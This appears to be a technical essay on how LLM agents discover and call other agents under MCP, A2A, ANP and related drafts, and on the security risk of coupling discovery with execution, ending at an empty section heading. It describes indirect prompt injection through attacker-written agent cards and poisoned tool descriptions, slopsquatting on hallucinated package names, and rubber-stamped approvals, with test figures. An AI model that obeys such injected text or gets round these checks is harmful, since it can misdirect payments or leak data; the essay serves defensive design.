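# Coupling Agent Discovery with Execution: Security Risks and Ways to Keep the Steps Apart

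## How one agent finds and calls another

Agent discovery is the process by which one program finds another that can do part of its work and learns how to call it. For most of the history of computing, a developer read a service's documentation, chose the service and wrote its address into the code. Software agents built on large language models (LLMs) increasingly find services themselves in the middle of a task, and can call them immediately. Because that call may move money or delete files, it matters which checks happen between discovery and the call, and who makes them.

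An LLM by itself only turns text into more text. An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop. In each pass, according to *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the program gets a plan from the model, acts on outside tools and services, and observes the results. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) distinguishes agents from ordinary automated workflows by what determines the next step. A programmer fixes a workflow's steps in advance, while the model's output determines an agent's next step.

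Such an agent soon runs into things it cannot do. The model may understand an invoice but have no access to a bank account. Another company may own the data it needs, or a specialist agent may already do the job better. Jimenez and colleagues therefore treat discovery as one of the actions in the loop. When the agent's current tools are not enough, it queries a source and adds the results to its working set.

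For example, an accounts department might run a host agent, which has the task and calls other agents to do parts of it. The host agent must pay an invoice for €4,800. Agent A is a payments agent that the company has used for a year and trusts. Agent B is new and also offers to pay invoices, but an attacker controls its entire description.

### MCP and A2A

Two open standards matter most here. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, as the Agentic AI Foundation recounts, and the project's July 2026 release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a database query or a weather report. The AI application runs one MCP client for each server it talks to. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's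 *Architecture* (2026), the application controls which connections to permit, enforces consent rules and keeps the full conversation, of which each server gets only the part it needs. (MCP's documents use the word "host" for that application. The host agent in the payments example is such an application together with its model.)

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June; *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates the current version to March 2026. The calling agent sends a message. The remote agent either answers directly or opens a task, reports the task's state as it progresses (such as working, completed or failed) and returns the output, for example a document or a block of data. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the caller never sees its model, memory, tools or plan.

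The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends using MCP for tools and A2A for agents. One job can easily involve both. The host agent would reach agent A over A2A, and agent A might then reach the bank through an MCP server that the host agent has no information about.

### Three ways to find an agent

A2A defines a standard format for the agent card, a file in which an agent describes itself. The way others obtain the card can vary, and the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes three common methods.

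Fixed configuration is the oldest method. Before the host agent runs, somebody writes another agent's address or whole description into its settings. The accounts department's administrator would enter only agent A, so the host agent would never find agent B. MCP relies on this method because, as Jimenez and colleagues note, the base protocol has no means of finding servers, so a person has to supply each server's address or the command that starts it. The drawback is that the host agent can use only what someone thought of beforehand.

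The second route is a file at a known web address. An agent's owner publishes the card at /.well-known/agent-card.json on their own domain, and anyone who knows the domain can fetch it. Whoever controls the domain also controls the card. Public use of this route is still limited. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 cards. Such a probe cannot reach cards inside company networks, so we can infer little about private use from this figure.

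Querying a registry requires less prior knowledge, because the host agent need not have heard of any of the candidates. A registry is a service that stores descriptions and answers questions about them, such as which agents can pay an invoice. This lets the host find new agents, whether or not they are honest. The publisher controls what an entry says, while the registry's operator controls which entries to admit and how to order the results. A2A has no standard registry, and in the second part of the guide, Ghumare tells builders with many agents to expect to build or buy their own index. MCP has a central registry for public servers, still in preview, which Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes. It uses the domain name system to manage the names under which publishers list their servers, which helps establish who published an entry but not whether the server behaves well.

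For the payments example, suppose that the company queries a registry and that both A and B have entries in it.

### What a description contains

Version 1.0 of A2A defines fourteen fields for an agent card, eight of them required. Below is an example of a short card for agent A, with the fields grouped by purpose. The right column marks the fields that hold natural language for a model to read, following Guirao Aguilera and colleagues.

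| Field | Content in agent A's card | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| name | Payments | Free text, read by the model |
| description | Pays supplier invoices by bank transfer and returns a receipt | Free text, read by the model |
| skills | "Pay an invoice": transfers the amount due to the supplier. Example request: "Pay invoice 1042 by Friday" | Free text, read by the model |
| provider | Example Pay Ltd, pay.example.com | Free text, with a web address |
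| supportedInterfaces | pay.example.com/a2a/v1, JSON-RPC, protocol version 1.0 | Address for calls |
| securitySchemes | OpenID Connect, with the address of the login service | Security setting |
| signatures | None (optional) | Security setting |
| version, capabilities, defaultInputModes, defaultOutputModes | 1.0.0; no streaming; JSON in and out | Technical settings |

The actual format is a little less neatly divided than this sorting suggests. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows an optional plain-language description in a security scheme and in an extension declared under "capabilities". A model may or may not read these descriptions, depending on how much of the card the host agent's developer includes in the model's input.

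Agent B's card has the same fields and format, and the attacker fills in every field. The attacker needs only an inexpensive domain. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues assume that a hostile card will pass every format check.

MCP tools come with a smaller description, which the client gets by sending the server a "tools/list" request. The reply gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is "get_weather", which takes one input, a location. The application gives the list to the model, the model picks a tool, and the client sends a "tools/call" request with the tool's name and the chosen inputs. The list can change, so the server sets how long a client may keep its copy (five minutes in the example) and can notify clients that have subscribed to updates.

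The 28 July 2026 version of MCP removed the opening handshake in which client and server agreed on their features, though many descriptions, including that of Jimenez and colleagues, still include it. A client can call a tool immediately or first send a "server/discover" request for an overview.

### From lookup to execution

The invoice now passes through seven steps. Real systems combine or skip some of them, so Jimenez and colleagues give no fixed sequence. In their account, MCP goes directly from local configuration to interaction, with no step that establishes trust. The full sequence still shows whose data is moving at each point.

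During lookup, the host agent sends the registry a query and gets back pointers to two candidates, A and B. The query already reveals something about the task, and the registry's operator controls the answer.

Next the host agent fetches the description, or card, behind each pointer. Publishers host the cards on their own servers and control every field. An encrypted web connection shows that a card came from a certain domain. If the publisher has signed the card, the host agent can also check that the holder of a particular key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims.

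Selection means choosing one candidate. In the process that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe, the free-text fields are added to the user's request in the model's context window, the text that the model works from, and the model then names its choice. A developer can instead use a fixed table that maps each kind of job to an agent. A2A itself does not help with this choice, because the names, tags and examples that make up its skills have no formal meaning. The company controls the prompt's layout, but outsiders wrote part of its content, and the attacker wrote the text for agent B.

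Authentication establishes the identity of both parties. The host agent should check the remote server's certificate against authorities it trusts, and the remote agent must check the caller on every request according to the requirements it has declared. The card lists the accepted authentication methods. The host agent obtains a credential, such as a login token, through a separate channel and sends it with each request. The card's publisher therefore decides what kind of credential is required, while the service that issues the credential decides who gets one.

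Authorization is separate from identification, since a party can prove who it is and still have no right to do the job. Agent A has to decide whether this caller may order payments, and the A2A Project's specification leaves that logic to whoever builds agent A. The company has to decide whether A may handle this invoice at all. Ghumare advises verifying the signature and then deciding separately whether to delegate work to the organization behind the key. The Model Context Protocol specification uses "SHOULD" in recommending that a human always be able to deny a tool call, which makes it a strong recommendation that an implementer can depart from.

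During invocation, the host agent sends a request whose contents it controls. Here, the request carries the invoice, the amount, the supplier's bank details and the credential out of the company. The card's publisher chooses where the request can go by listing addresses in the "supportedInterfaces" field, and the client uses the first entry whose transport it supports.

The next step is execution, in which agent A transfers the €4,800. Agent A's operator controls this whole step, and the host agent sees only the task's state and, at the end, a receipt. If agent A needs another credential or a human's approval, it can pause the task and ask. The receipt goes back into the host agent's loop as more text written by someone else.

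The code is much shorter than this description. Ghumare shows that a client using A2A's Python software kit needs three calls: fetch the card, build a connection from it, and send the message while reading the replies. The developer has to add the steps that choose between A and B and decide whether the chosen agent may handle the company's money. If the developer adds neither, discovery remains coupled to execution.

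### Prompt injection and attack surface

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model treats as an instruction. It works because instructions and other content both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. Wibowo and Polyzos list leaked data and unauthorized tool calls as typical results. The attacker need not be the user, because in indirect prompt injection the hostile text is in something the agent retrieves, such as a web page, an email or the description field of agent B's card.

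The attack surface of a system is the set of points through which an attacker can put something into it or get something out. For a host agent with a single preset payments agent, A, those points include the invoices it reads, A's replies and the settings file that holds A's address. A host agent that queries a registry has all of these, plus the registry's answers and the text of every card it fetches. Wibowo and Polyzos argue that each new capability adds to any agent's attack surface. The number of entry points does not measure danger, however, because some are easy to guard and others give an attacker access to nothing important.

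## What it means for discovery and execution to be coupled

Discovery and execution are coupled when the output of discovery can reach execution without an independent check. For the accounts department's host agent, that output is the registry's answer and the two cards behind it, including the addresses and login requirements they list. An independent check can stop the call and is based on something that the supplier of the output does not control, such as the company's own list of approved payment agents.

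A format check does not qualify, because the attacker writes agent B's card to pass it. A signature check alone does not qualify either, since B can sign its own card with its own key. Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, a test of how attacks spread through groups of agents, give a formula that makes the difference exact. For an object x, such as a card or a message, and an action a:

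Auth(x, a) = Valid(x) ∧ Allowed(x, a)

The symbol ∧ means "and". Valid(x) is true if x meets the protocol's rules on identity, format and interaction. Allowed(x, a) is true if the current task, roles and policy give x authority over action a. Agent B's card is valid, but nobody has allowed B to pay the company's invoices. A coupled host agent acts as soon as Valid(x) is true, whether or not Allowed(x, a) is true.

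A check is independent only relative to a particular party. A registry that drops badly rated agents from its results provides a check independent of agent B's publisher, but it offers no protection against the registry's operator. Anyone who describes a system as decoupled should therefore name the party it guards against. A ten-line program that compares the chosen agent's domain with an approved list is an independent check, even with no human involved. Human approval adds little if the employee who clicks "approve" has read only B's description of itself.

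A system can be coupled in one way but not another. For example, a company might approve agent A by name but still send the invoice to whatever address A's card lists that day. Discovery data can determine who joins a task, which interface the caller uses, and where the request goes, and Liu and colleagues treat these as separate cases.

Their results also show why the whole path matters. Across three model set-ups, attacks on a single protocol step often succeeded at least 90% of the time, but the share of those successes that affected the task ranged from 7.1% to 100%. In one example, misleading metadata causes a coordinating agent to ask the wrong service whether payments have been approved. The next agent may accept the answer and mark the payments ready, or verify the approval and hold them. Those later agents were also LLM agents, free to verify or not, so a low rate in one condition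 is weak evidence that they can be relied on as a check.

### Five arrangements that share the name

The word "coupling" can refer to five arrangements, and only some of them affect security.

*AI Agent Discovery and Invocation Protocol* (Cui, Chao and Du, 2026) covers both finding an agent and calling it. This is only a matter of packaging, because splitting the document in two would not change any message on the network. Cui, Chao and Du combine the two for convenience. In a March 2026 talk, they complained that developers must write custom glue code for every agent framework (Chao, Cui and Du, 2026). Separate documents do not guarantee a check between finding an agent and calling it, either. The Agentic Resource Discovery specification covers only cataloging and search. As *ARD Binding for AGTP* (Hood, 2026) describes it, agents then connect over each resource's own protocol, so a host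 agent could still call the top search result immediately.

Discovery and execution can be coupled because the same operator runs both. In Ant Group's Bot Coordination Service, which Liu and colleagues tested, one central service registers agents, answers searches and routes messages. This affects security even when no check is missing. A dishonest operator could recommend agent B to a company and also deliver the company's invoice to B. The operator's checks don't protect the company from the operator, so the company has to make its own. A milder form of this coupling is common under A2A, where the server that provides an agent's card often belongs to whoever runs the agent.

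With automatic calling, the host agent calls what it finds with no decision in between, which is coupling as defined above. *Agent Discovery Landscape*, a July 2026 slide deck by Jiménez, Feng and colleagues, goes straight from finding a new tool to using it, with no step for deciding whether to trust it. In its demonstration, an agent named Alice finds another, Bob, through a directory and invokes the tools described in the metadata, all in about 300 lines of Python. The demonstration works without a trust decision, though a product could add one.

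In a shared context, the model reads agent descriptions in the same input it uses to generate calls. If an attacker wrote agent B's description, the attacker can influence the model's choice between agents A and B. This is easy to overlook because the system appears to have a selection step. A second model that reads the same descriptions has the same weakness. An approved list outside the model solves the problem for the choice of agent, but B's description may still be in the context when the model decides on other calls.

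Finally, the lookup itself may run code, as when a client has to start a program on the user's computer to learn which tools it offers. This is the strictest kind of coupling because execution begins before there is a description to check. Any useful check therefore has to come before the lookup.

### The survey's five components

In a July 2026 survey for a proposed working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, Jimenez and colleagues divide the work of agent systems into five components: lookup, name, description, trust and interaction. Lookup finds a candidate and returns a pointer to it, usually a name. The name is a stable identifier or address that leads to a description, which tells a caller what the agent is and how to use it. Trust covers the mechanisms for establishing whether a caller can rely on the name and description, such as signed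 domain records, public keys and login tokens. Interaction covers the protocols that carry the requests.

Jimenez and colleagues then record which components each of fifteen mechanisms provides. These are six of them, with a dash where the survey treats the component as out of scope or left to another mechanism:

| Mechanism | Lookup | Name | Description | Trust | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
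| A2A agent cards | Well-known web address | – | Agent card | Authentication listed in the card | – |
| DNS-AID, which uses the domain name system | Domain name query | Domain name | – | Signed domain records | – |
| AGNTCY Agent Directory Service | Query to a distributed index | Content identifier | Structured record | – | – |
| MCP | Local configuration | – | Capabilities | – | JSON-RPC messages |
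| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | Crawling or an index | Decentralized identifier | Structured file | Decentralized identifier | HTTP |
| AI Agent Discovery and Invocation Protocol | Search by meaning | – | Capabilities | – | Invocation |

Five of the fifteen systems surveyed extend from lookup to interaction, and three of those five have a dash under trust: MCP, the AI Agent Discovery and Invocation Protocol, and a research framework called Internet of Agents. A dash doesn't prove that a check is missing. The same survey lists the web addresses where an MCP client can find out how to log in, and the invocation protocol's text requires encryption and, except for public searches, authentication.

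A full row also proves little, because none of the five components is a decision. Trust concerns whether a name and description are reliable, not whether a company wants a particular agent to pay a particular invoice. The framework has no separate component for selection or for the company's own permission, the steps where an independent check would normally go. In the survey, "bundling" therefore describes how much of the job a mechanism covers. Jimenez and colleagues use it to explain why one mechanism cannot simply replace another.

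### ANP's single exchange

ANP is an open protocol for agents that belong to different organizations. According to Jimenez and colleagues, ANP "may perform all five components in a single protocol exchange". If so, a host agent would find, identify and call an unknown agent in one step.

In *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*, ANP's own designers, Chang, Lin and colleagues (2025), make the narrower claim that the protocol combines identity authentication, permission verification and data exchange in one request. The caller puts its decentralized identifier and a signature in the header of its first request. The server verifies the signature with the public key published for that identifier, and can return a token for later requests. Before this, the caller fetches a list of agents from a known address on a domain, or queries a search service, and then fetches the description of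 the agent it wants. Liu and colleagues describe a similar sequence, and *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) summarizes the flow as discovery, authentication, secure session and interaction. The single request therefore seems to merge only trust and interaction, not discovery.

Even that merger doesn't have to remove a check. In the W3C Community Group's draft specification, which builds on ANP's identity method, the server returns one error code when a signature fails and another when the caller's identity is proven but the caller lacks permission. The server checks both before it acts, even though the request arrives as one message.

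Those decisions protect the agent receiving the call but do little for the host agent. The invoice leaves the company with the first request, so the host agent has to decide before sending it. The W3C group's draft leaves that decision to the caller, which reads descriptions, makes a plan locally and then picks an interface. If a language model does all three, the steps still share a context.

ANP does offer a strong check for payments. Chang and colleagues define a separate key for high-risk operations such as transferring funds, and the agent may sign with it only after a human explicitly confirms, for instance with a fingerprint or password. Someone in the accounts department would therefore have to approve the €4,800 payment. This works only if developers keep the key out of the agent's reach. The white paper includes this instruction, but the protocol cannot enforce it.

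One optional part of ANP comes closer to coupling. Two agents without a common format can negotiate one in natural language. Each agent then generates code to handle the format, deploys it and tests it with the other. Text from an unfamiliar agent therefore influences code that runs before the actual task starts. Without a review of that code or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what it can access), learning how to call the other agent already involves execution.

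### One document, two endpoints and a gateway

The AI Agent Discovery and Invocation Protocol is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months and is not an official standard. Jimenez and colleagues cite its February 2026 version, which has since been replaced by the July 2026 version.

In that newer version, Cui and colleagues give searching and calling separate endpoints. The host agent sends its task to the registry's search endpoint and receives a ranked list of candidates. It may then fetch more information or decline every candidate. To call one, it sends another request to the address in that agent's metadata. At least in the design, the two steps share only a specification.

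The protocol allows the host agent to make a decision between search and invocation but does not require one. A search result can already contain the agent's address, the name of the operation, the login method and a match score. A developer could write a loop that sends every invoice to the agent with the highest score, and nothing in the search or invocation rules would prevent it. Discovery and execution would then be coupled through automatic calling. A result may also include a reason for the match, but the draft prohibits clients from treating that reason as a security assertion.

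A client can also send its call to the shared address of an optional gateway, which forwards it to the agent. In the first version of the draft, Cui (2025) drew the registry and the gateway as a single box, which suggests that one operator runs both. The July 2026 version lets the client name its target in the request. It also requires the gateway to verify that the requester has permission to call that agent and that operation, and the gateway must not accept the named target as proof of permission. The February version, Cui (2026), had only a general requirement that search results and calls respect each client's permissions.

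Whether the new rule separates discovery from execution depends on who runs the gateway. If the company runs it and allows the host agent to call only agent A, the gateway blocks a call to B even if the model has chosen B. If the registry's operator runs it, the party that recommended B also decides whether the call goes through, and B may well accept calls from anyone with an account.

A gateway that took a task, picked an agent and forwarded the request in one call would completely couple discovery and execution from the host agent's side. The draft does not define such a call, but it lets a gateway work out the target from an earlier session instead of from the request, so an implementer would need to add little to support one.

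### A discovery service that negotiates access

The Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP) is a proposal from Chris Hood of the company Nomotic. *AGTP Agent Discovery and Name Service* (Hood, 2026) uses separate mechanisms to determine which agents are active now, which of them can do a given job, and which identifier belongs to a given name. All three are parts of discovery, so separating them does not separate discovery from execution. This layering also matters little for behavior. The June 2026 version reorganized the document around these layers, but the format of the discovery messages is unchanged and software built for the previous version still works with it.

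A more important feature is what Hood calls scope negotiation. Each AGTP request carries an authority scope, a list of the things the caller may do, such as "audit:read". When the host agent searches for candidates, the discovery service may also tell it which scope it will need to work with each one. Hood defines this as a declaration by the service, so "negotiation" overstates it, but it still puts information about the caller's powers in the discovery results.

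A dishonest service could therefore declare more scope than the job needs so that the host agent requests too much. Hood describes this attack and forbids agents from blindly requesting the declared scope. They must compare it with their own authorization and request only what the task needs. A host agent that does this keeps discovery and execution separate at this step. But if a host agent's code copies the declared scope into a credential request, and the credential service grants whatever is requested, the discovery service effectively sets the host agent's powers.

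The draft's other checks guard against different parties. The host agent must verify the discovery service's signature on the results, which protects against forgery by an outsider but not against a bad recommendation from the service. The service ranks candidates by a weighted sum, with 0.4 for a behavioral trust score and 0.3 each for trust tier and fit with the task. A governance platform assigns the behavioral score independently of agent B's publisher, so B could not award itself a high one. The company still has to trust the platform and the service.

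In Hood's worked example, the host agent's search already carries permission to delegate work, although a search needs only permission to search. The host agent therefore has permission to delegate before it knows which agent will do the work. AGTP would separate discovery from execution more clearly if the host agent received permission to delegate only after the company's own policy had approved a particular agent.

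### A peer fixed in advance

A fixed configuration that names only agent A decouples the choice of agent from execution. An administrator chose A earlier and independently, and the host agent cannot call any other agent, so there is almost nothing to discover. The host agent's call to A looks automatic because it involves no decision at run time.

How long that remains true depends on what the administrator saved in the settings. If the settings contain A's whole description, any change to it requires another edit. If they contain only A's domain, the host agent may fetch the card again before each task, and a new address in the card can redirect the invoice without anyone's approval. Discovery and execution are then still coupled, even though the domain is fixed. The host agent would restore the check if it compared the new card with the approved one and stopped when the address differed.

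MCP's step from local configuration to interaction is the same case, except that the client also learns about the server's tools after connecting, and the list of tools can change. The choice of server is decoupled because a person makes it, but the choice of tool is coupled through the shared context unless a person or a fixed rule approves each tool.

A fixed peer may also discover other agents itself. Under A2A, the host agent cannot see how agent A works, so A might search a registry for a cheaper bank-transfer agent and call the first result without the host knowing. The company's approved list has no effect inside A, so the company would still be exposed to coupling there even though it had decoupled its own host agent.

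## The argument that coupling widens the attack surface

The security case against coupling has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Outsiders can write to what discovery returns.
2. Execution carries authority, such as credentials, private data and the power to act.
3. Coupling lets the first reach the second without an independent check.
4. So each party able to publish a description gains a possible path to each power the host agent holds.

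In the payments example, agent B's owner writes a card, the host agent can order payments, and no component in between checks whether B should have any influence over the company's money. The conclusion follows from the premises, but it concerns only possible attack paths. Whether coupling makes the company less safe also depends on how useful each path is to an attacker and what new weaknesses a check would introduce.

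### Measuring an attack surface

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing versions of a system by counting opportunities for attack instead of bugs. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing then developed a formal definition. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) presents this definition, which divides the surface into three parts. Methods are the functions that receive data from outside the system or send data out. Channels are the connections an attacker can use, such as network sockets. Data means stored items, such as files, that an attacker can use to pass something in or get something out.

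Each item x contributes according to a ratio:

r(x) = damage potential of x ÷ effort needed to use x

A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with. Effort is the work of obtaining the access rights that an attacker needs to use the item. The attack surface is then a set of three totals, over all methods m, channels c and data items d:

( Σ r(m), Σ r(c), Σ r(d) )

Manadhata and Wing's group call a plain count misleading because it gives a function with full administrator rights the same weight as one with almost none. A larger total means that an attacker can probably exploit a system's existing flaws with less effort and do more damage, not that the system has more flaws. The group intended the method for comparing similar systems and applied it to pairs of mail servers and file-transfer servers. It therefore suits the comparison here, between the same host agent with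 and without a check.

In a host agent, the function that fetches cards is a method, the connection to the registry is a channel, and a saved card is a data item. Manadhata and colleagues also count a function as an entry point if it receives outside data indirectly, through another function. If text from a card shapes the details of a payment, the payment function is arguably an entry point too, even though no outsider can call it. The researchers had no tool to trace these indirect routes automatically, so they left many out and describe their totals as underestimates. Tracing is even harder with a language model, because any text in its context may affect any call.

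A check can lower the total by raising the effort an attack takes. B's owner needs only a cheap domain to reach a host agent that has no check. If the company keeps an approved list, the owner must break into agent A's server or persuade an administrator to approve B.

### Counting paths in the payments case

Suppose the registry returns ten cards from ten publishers, including A and B. The host agent has four powers: it can order payments, send email from the company's account, delete accounting records and read the file of suppliers' bank details. Each pair of a publisher and a power counts as one path if the publisher's text can influence how the host agent uses that power.

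With no check, there are 10 × 4 = 40 paths. An admission check discards the cards of unapproved publishers before the model reads them. If the company has approved two publishers, A and a backup payments agent, 2 × 4 = 8 paths remain. A second check, at each call, refuses any power that the current task does not need. Paying an invoice requires only two of the four powers, ordering a payment and reading bank details, so 2 × 2 = 4 paths remain.

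The powers differ in how much harm they can do. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) weights a tool 0 if it only reads, 1 if its changes are easy to reverse, and 4 if it deletes something, moves money or sends something out. The last column uses these weights.

| Arrangement | Publishers whose text reaches the model | Powers available | Paths | Weighted paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
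| No check | 10 | 4 | 40 | 120 |
| Admission check only | 2 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Check at each call only | 10 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Both checks | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The admission check has to come before the model reads the cards. If the model reads all ten and the approved list only restricts which agent it may call, the count stays at 40, because B's text can still influence an email, a deletion or a payment that the model makes through A.

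*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent's attack surface as growing with the product of its tools, credentials, memory and channels, not their sum. The first row of the table fits that description, since an eleventh publisher would add four paths and a fifth power would add ten. With an admission check, an unapproved eleventh publisher would add no paths.

The count doesn't reflect that most publishers are not attackers, or that a model may ignore a hostile card. It also scores reading as zero, although a leaked file of bank details could cost the company more than one bad payment. A check that also confirmed the payee and the amount would make a payment path nearly worthless to an attacker, but the count would stay the same. The count also omits paths that don't start with a publisher, such as those from the registry's operator or from the text of an invoice.

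An attacker also needs only one path. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) assessed how a malicious customer might use a personal assistant agent that handles customer email to steal other customers' records. Running the agent's commands in a container without network access closed one route for the stolen data. Email and links in chat messages still worked, so the risk rating stayed at 9, or "very high". It fell to 3, or "moderate", only when the container was combined with a list of permitted email recipients and a filter on outgoing links. These ratings come from expert judgment, not from attacks on a running system. Still, they show why cutting 40 paths to 4 might reduce the risk by much less than 90% if one of the remaining four is easy to use.

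### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

Under Premise 3, a missing check is a weakness in itself, an idea much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for controlling access in shared computers, three of which apply directly here.

Complete mediation means checking that every access to every object is authorized, which requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. A coupled host agent makes the source hard to identify because its payment request carries the company's own valid credential. The payment service therefore treats the caller as legitimate and cannot detect that B's card prompted the request.

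Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, which different people or programs can hold, so that no single deception is enough to gain access. A coupled host agent requires only one key, the card. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies the same principle to coding agents, and argues that users give up this protection when they let one session read secrets, run commands and open network connections without asking.

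Least privilege means giving each program only the powers its job requires. This limits the damage when a check between discovery and execution is missing or fails, but it does not add such a check. In the table, least privilege reduces the number of powers, while an admission check reduces the number of publishers.

Saltzer and Schroeder present their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that violates one needs careful review but may be safe. The principles are therefore a reason to suspect coupled systems, but only tests of actual agents can show how much the missing check matters.

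### Fixed peers and withheld powers

Many host agents never query an open registry, and for them premise 1 may be false. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers often hard-code agent workflows, though it gives no figure. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found few public agent cards, which also suggests that open discovery is still rare, at least outside company networks. If an administrator has saved agent A's whole description, outsiders cannot alter what the host agent finds, and the conclusion does not follow.

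This objection is correct for such systems, but it covers fewer systems than it first appears. A host agent with a fixed address for A may still download a new card before each task. In *SOK*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that installing even a harmless tool can bring in packages from other publishers, some of which run code during installation. They also describe an attack that doesn't need a convincing description. Models sometimes invent plausible names for software packages, and an attacker can register those names in advance and wait for an agent to install one.

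Hard-coding also has security risks. Ferrag and colleagues argue that without a shared way to discover tools, developers are more likely to leave security gaps when they add or update a service by hand.

Premise 2 is usually true today. Yang and colleagues observe that agents often get broad permissions and long-lived credentials so they can finish their tasks. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) add that an attacker who steers a model's decisions can direct powerful tools without exploiting any flaw in the tools' code.

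However, a developer can withhold those powers until the task needs them. Iyer and Babu tested this with 100 simulated tools, using a method that hides each risky tool until the task requires it and a trusted step has authorized it. For instance, the tool for transferring funds appears only after a payment confirmation. They first tested a worst-case program that obeyed every injected instruction if it could see the necessary tool. With all tools visible, the program had access to 26 risky tools at each step, and every attack succeeded. With the method in place, it had access to an average of 0.18 risky tools per step, and no attack succeeded. Seven commercial and open language models also made no high-risk calls under attack when the method controlled their tools.

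The protection failed when an attacker could forge the authorization, and the attack success rate rose from 0 to 25%. The 25% reflects the share of test tasks that contained a risky shortcut (20 of 80), so it does not predict a rate for real systems. The result still shows that withholding a power from the host agent helps only if the agent can't obtain it based on text an outsider wrote. A host agent that gets its payment credential because B's card includes a request for one is as exposed as one that had the credential from the start.

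### One exchange or several

Splitting discovery from execution can itself cause security failures. Each connection between steps is custom code that may omit a check, and circumstances can change between steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that if an agent checks a permission at its first step and acts on it at its fifth, the permission may no longer be valid. It adds that agent frameworks rarely check again. An attacker could get a harmless card approved and then change the payment address before the call. A single authenticated exchange would leave less time to make that change.

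A classic argument also supports combining two of the steps. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* draws on Norm Hardy's 1988 account of the confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone else. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that names an object and proves the holder's right to use it. The accounts department could issue a ticket valid only for agent A, one invoice and €4,800. The host agent would then have no general payment permission that B's card could misdirect.

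These are good reasons to keep a name and a permission together, but they don't justify coupling. The company's decision to issue the ticket is an independent check. If the registry's operator instead issued tickets for whichever agents it recommended, the exchange could be just as well authenticated, but the company would have no check of its own. For Premise 3, who makes the decision matters much more than the number of messages.

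Separate steps can also stay closely linked. In *WebAgents*, Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs workflows that others publish as signed packages. The signature does not give a package permission to act. The user approves the package and its permissions and chooses a model, and the software records these choices and a digital fingerprint of the package in a plan. Just before running the workflow, the software checks everything again and stops if anything has changed.

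The system blocked all 716 rule violations in a test suite and accepted all 295 legitimate runs. The automated checks before a run typically took less than half a second. When Fenoglio and colleagues removed the final recheck, the system caught only 30.9% of the violations in the tests for that stage. The researchers wrote both the rules and the violations and simulated the outside services, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar attacks. But they show that an early check can't replace a later one, even when both compare the same package and permissions.

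### Checks that read the attacker's text

The host agent's model has to read B's text in order to judge B, and that text may contain instructions about how to judge it. This weakens a possible objection to premise 3, that the host agent already has a check because the model has instructions to reject suspicious cards.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, call a similar problem "trust inversion". A reviewer decides whether to admit a skill (a reusable set of instructions for an agent) by reading its specification, and the agent later follows that same specification. An attacker who writes the specification therefore supplies both the thing under review and the evidence for approving it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) identifies a related gap in user consent. Tampering during a skill's distribution can lead to prompt injection when the skill runs, and the consent step does not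 show the user that nobody legitimately granted the authority being used.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on what admission checks can settle. For example, two skills might have identical code that sends an email, but one specification tells the model to fill in a fixed template and the other tells it to copy a password into the message. If the reviewer's evidence leads to the same judgment on both, a sound review can't exempt either from checks at each call. Admission checks are still useful, since better evidence might distinguish the two skills, but passing one is sometimes not enough to justify dropping the check at each call.

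Their own system checks every call just before it runs. It derives the permitted actions from the user's authenticated request, and text that a model writes cannot add to them. On MCPTox, a test of poisoned MCP tool descriptions, the most effective group of attacks succeeded 33% to 87% of the time across three undefended models. An allowlist reduced this to between 1% and 16%, and the check at each call reduced it to at most 3%. These results support the order of the rows in the path table, but not the exact ratios.

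With the check, agents' performance fell by at most three percentage points on the full benchmarks, but the share of completed tasks fell from 67% to 33% in a smaller set of cases from one benchmark. Li and colleagues did not test a model that reviews its own calls, so their results don't show how often such a review would fail. They do show that there is a workable alternative whose rules come from a source the card's publisher cannot write to.

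A human reviewer is separate from the model but can still be a weak check. Nguyen and colleagues describe approval screens that show only "Update customer record" for a direct change to a production database. They also note that a job involving five agents can produce five approval requests in a row, which can lead people to approve them without looking. Their list of threats comes from AI-assisted analysis with expert review, and they don't measure how often this happens. For the €4,800 invoice, a screen showing the payee's account number next to the one on file would let the employee check it against information that B had not written.

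### The cost of another layer

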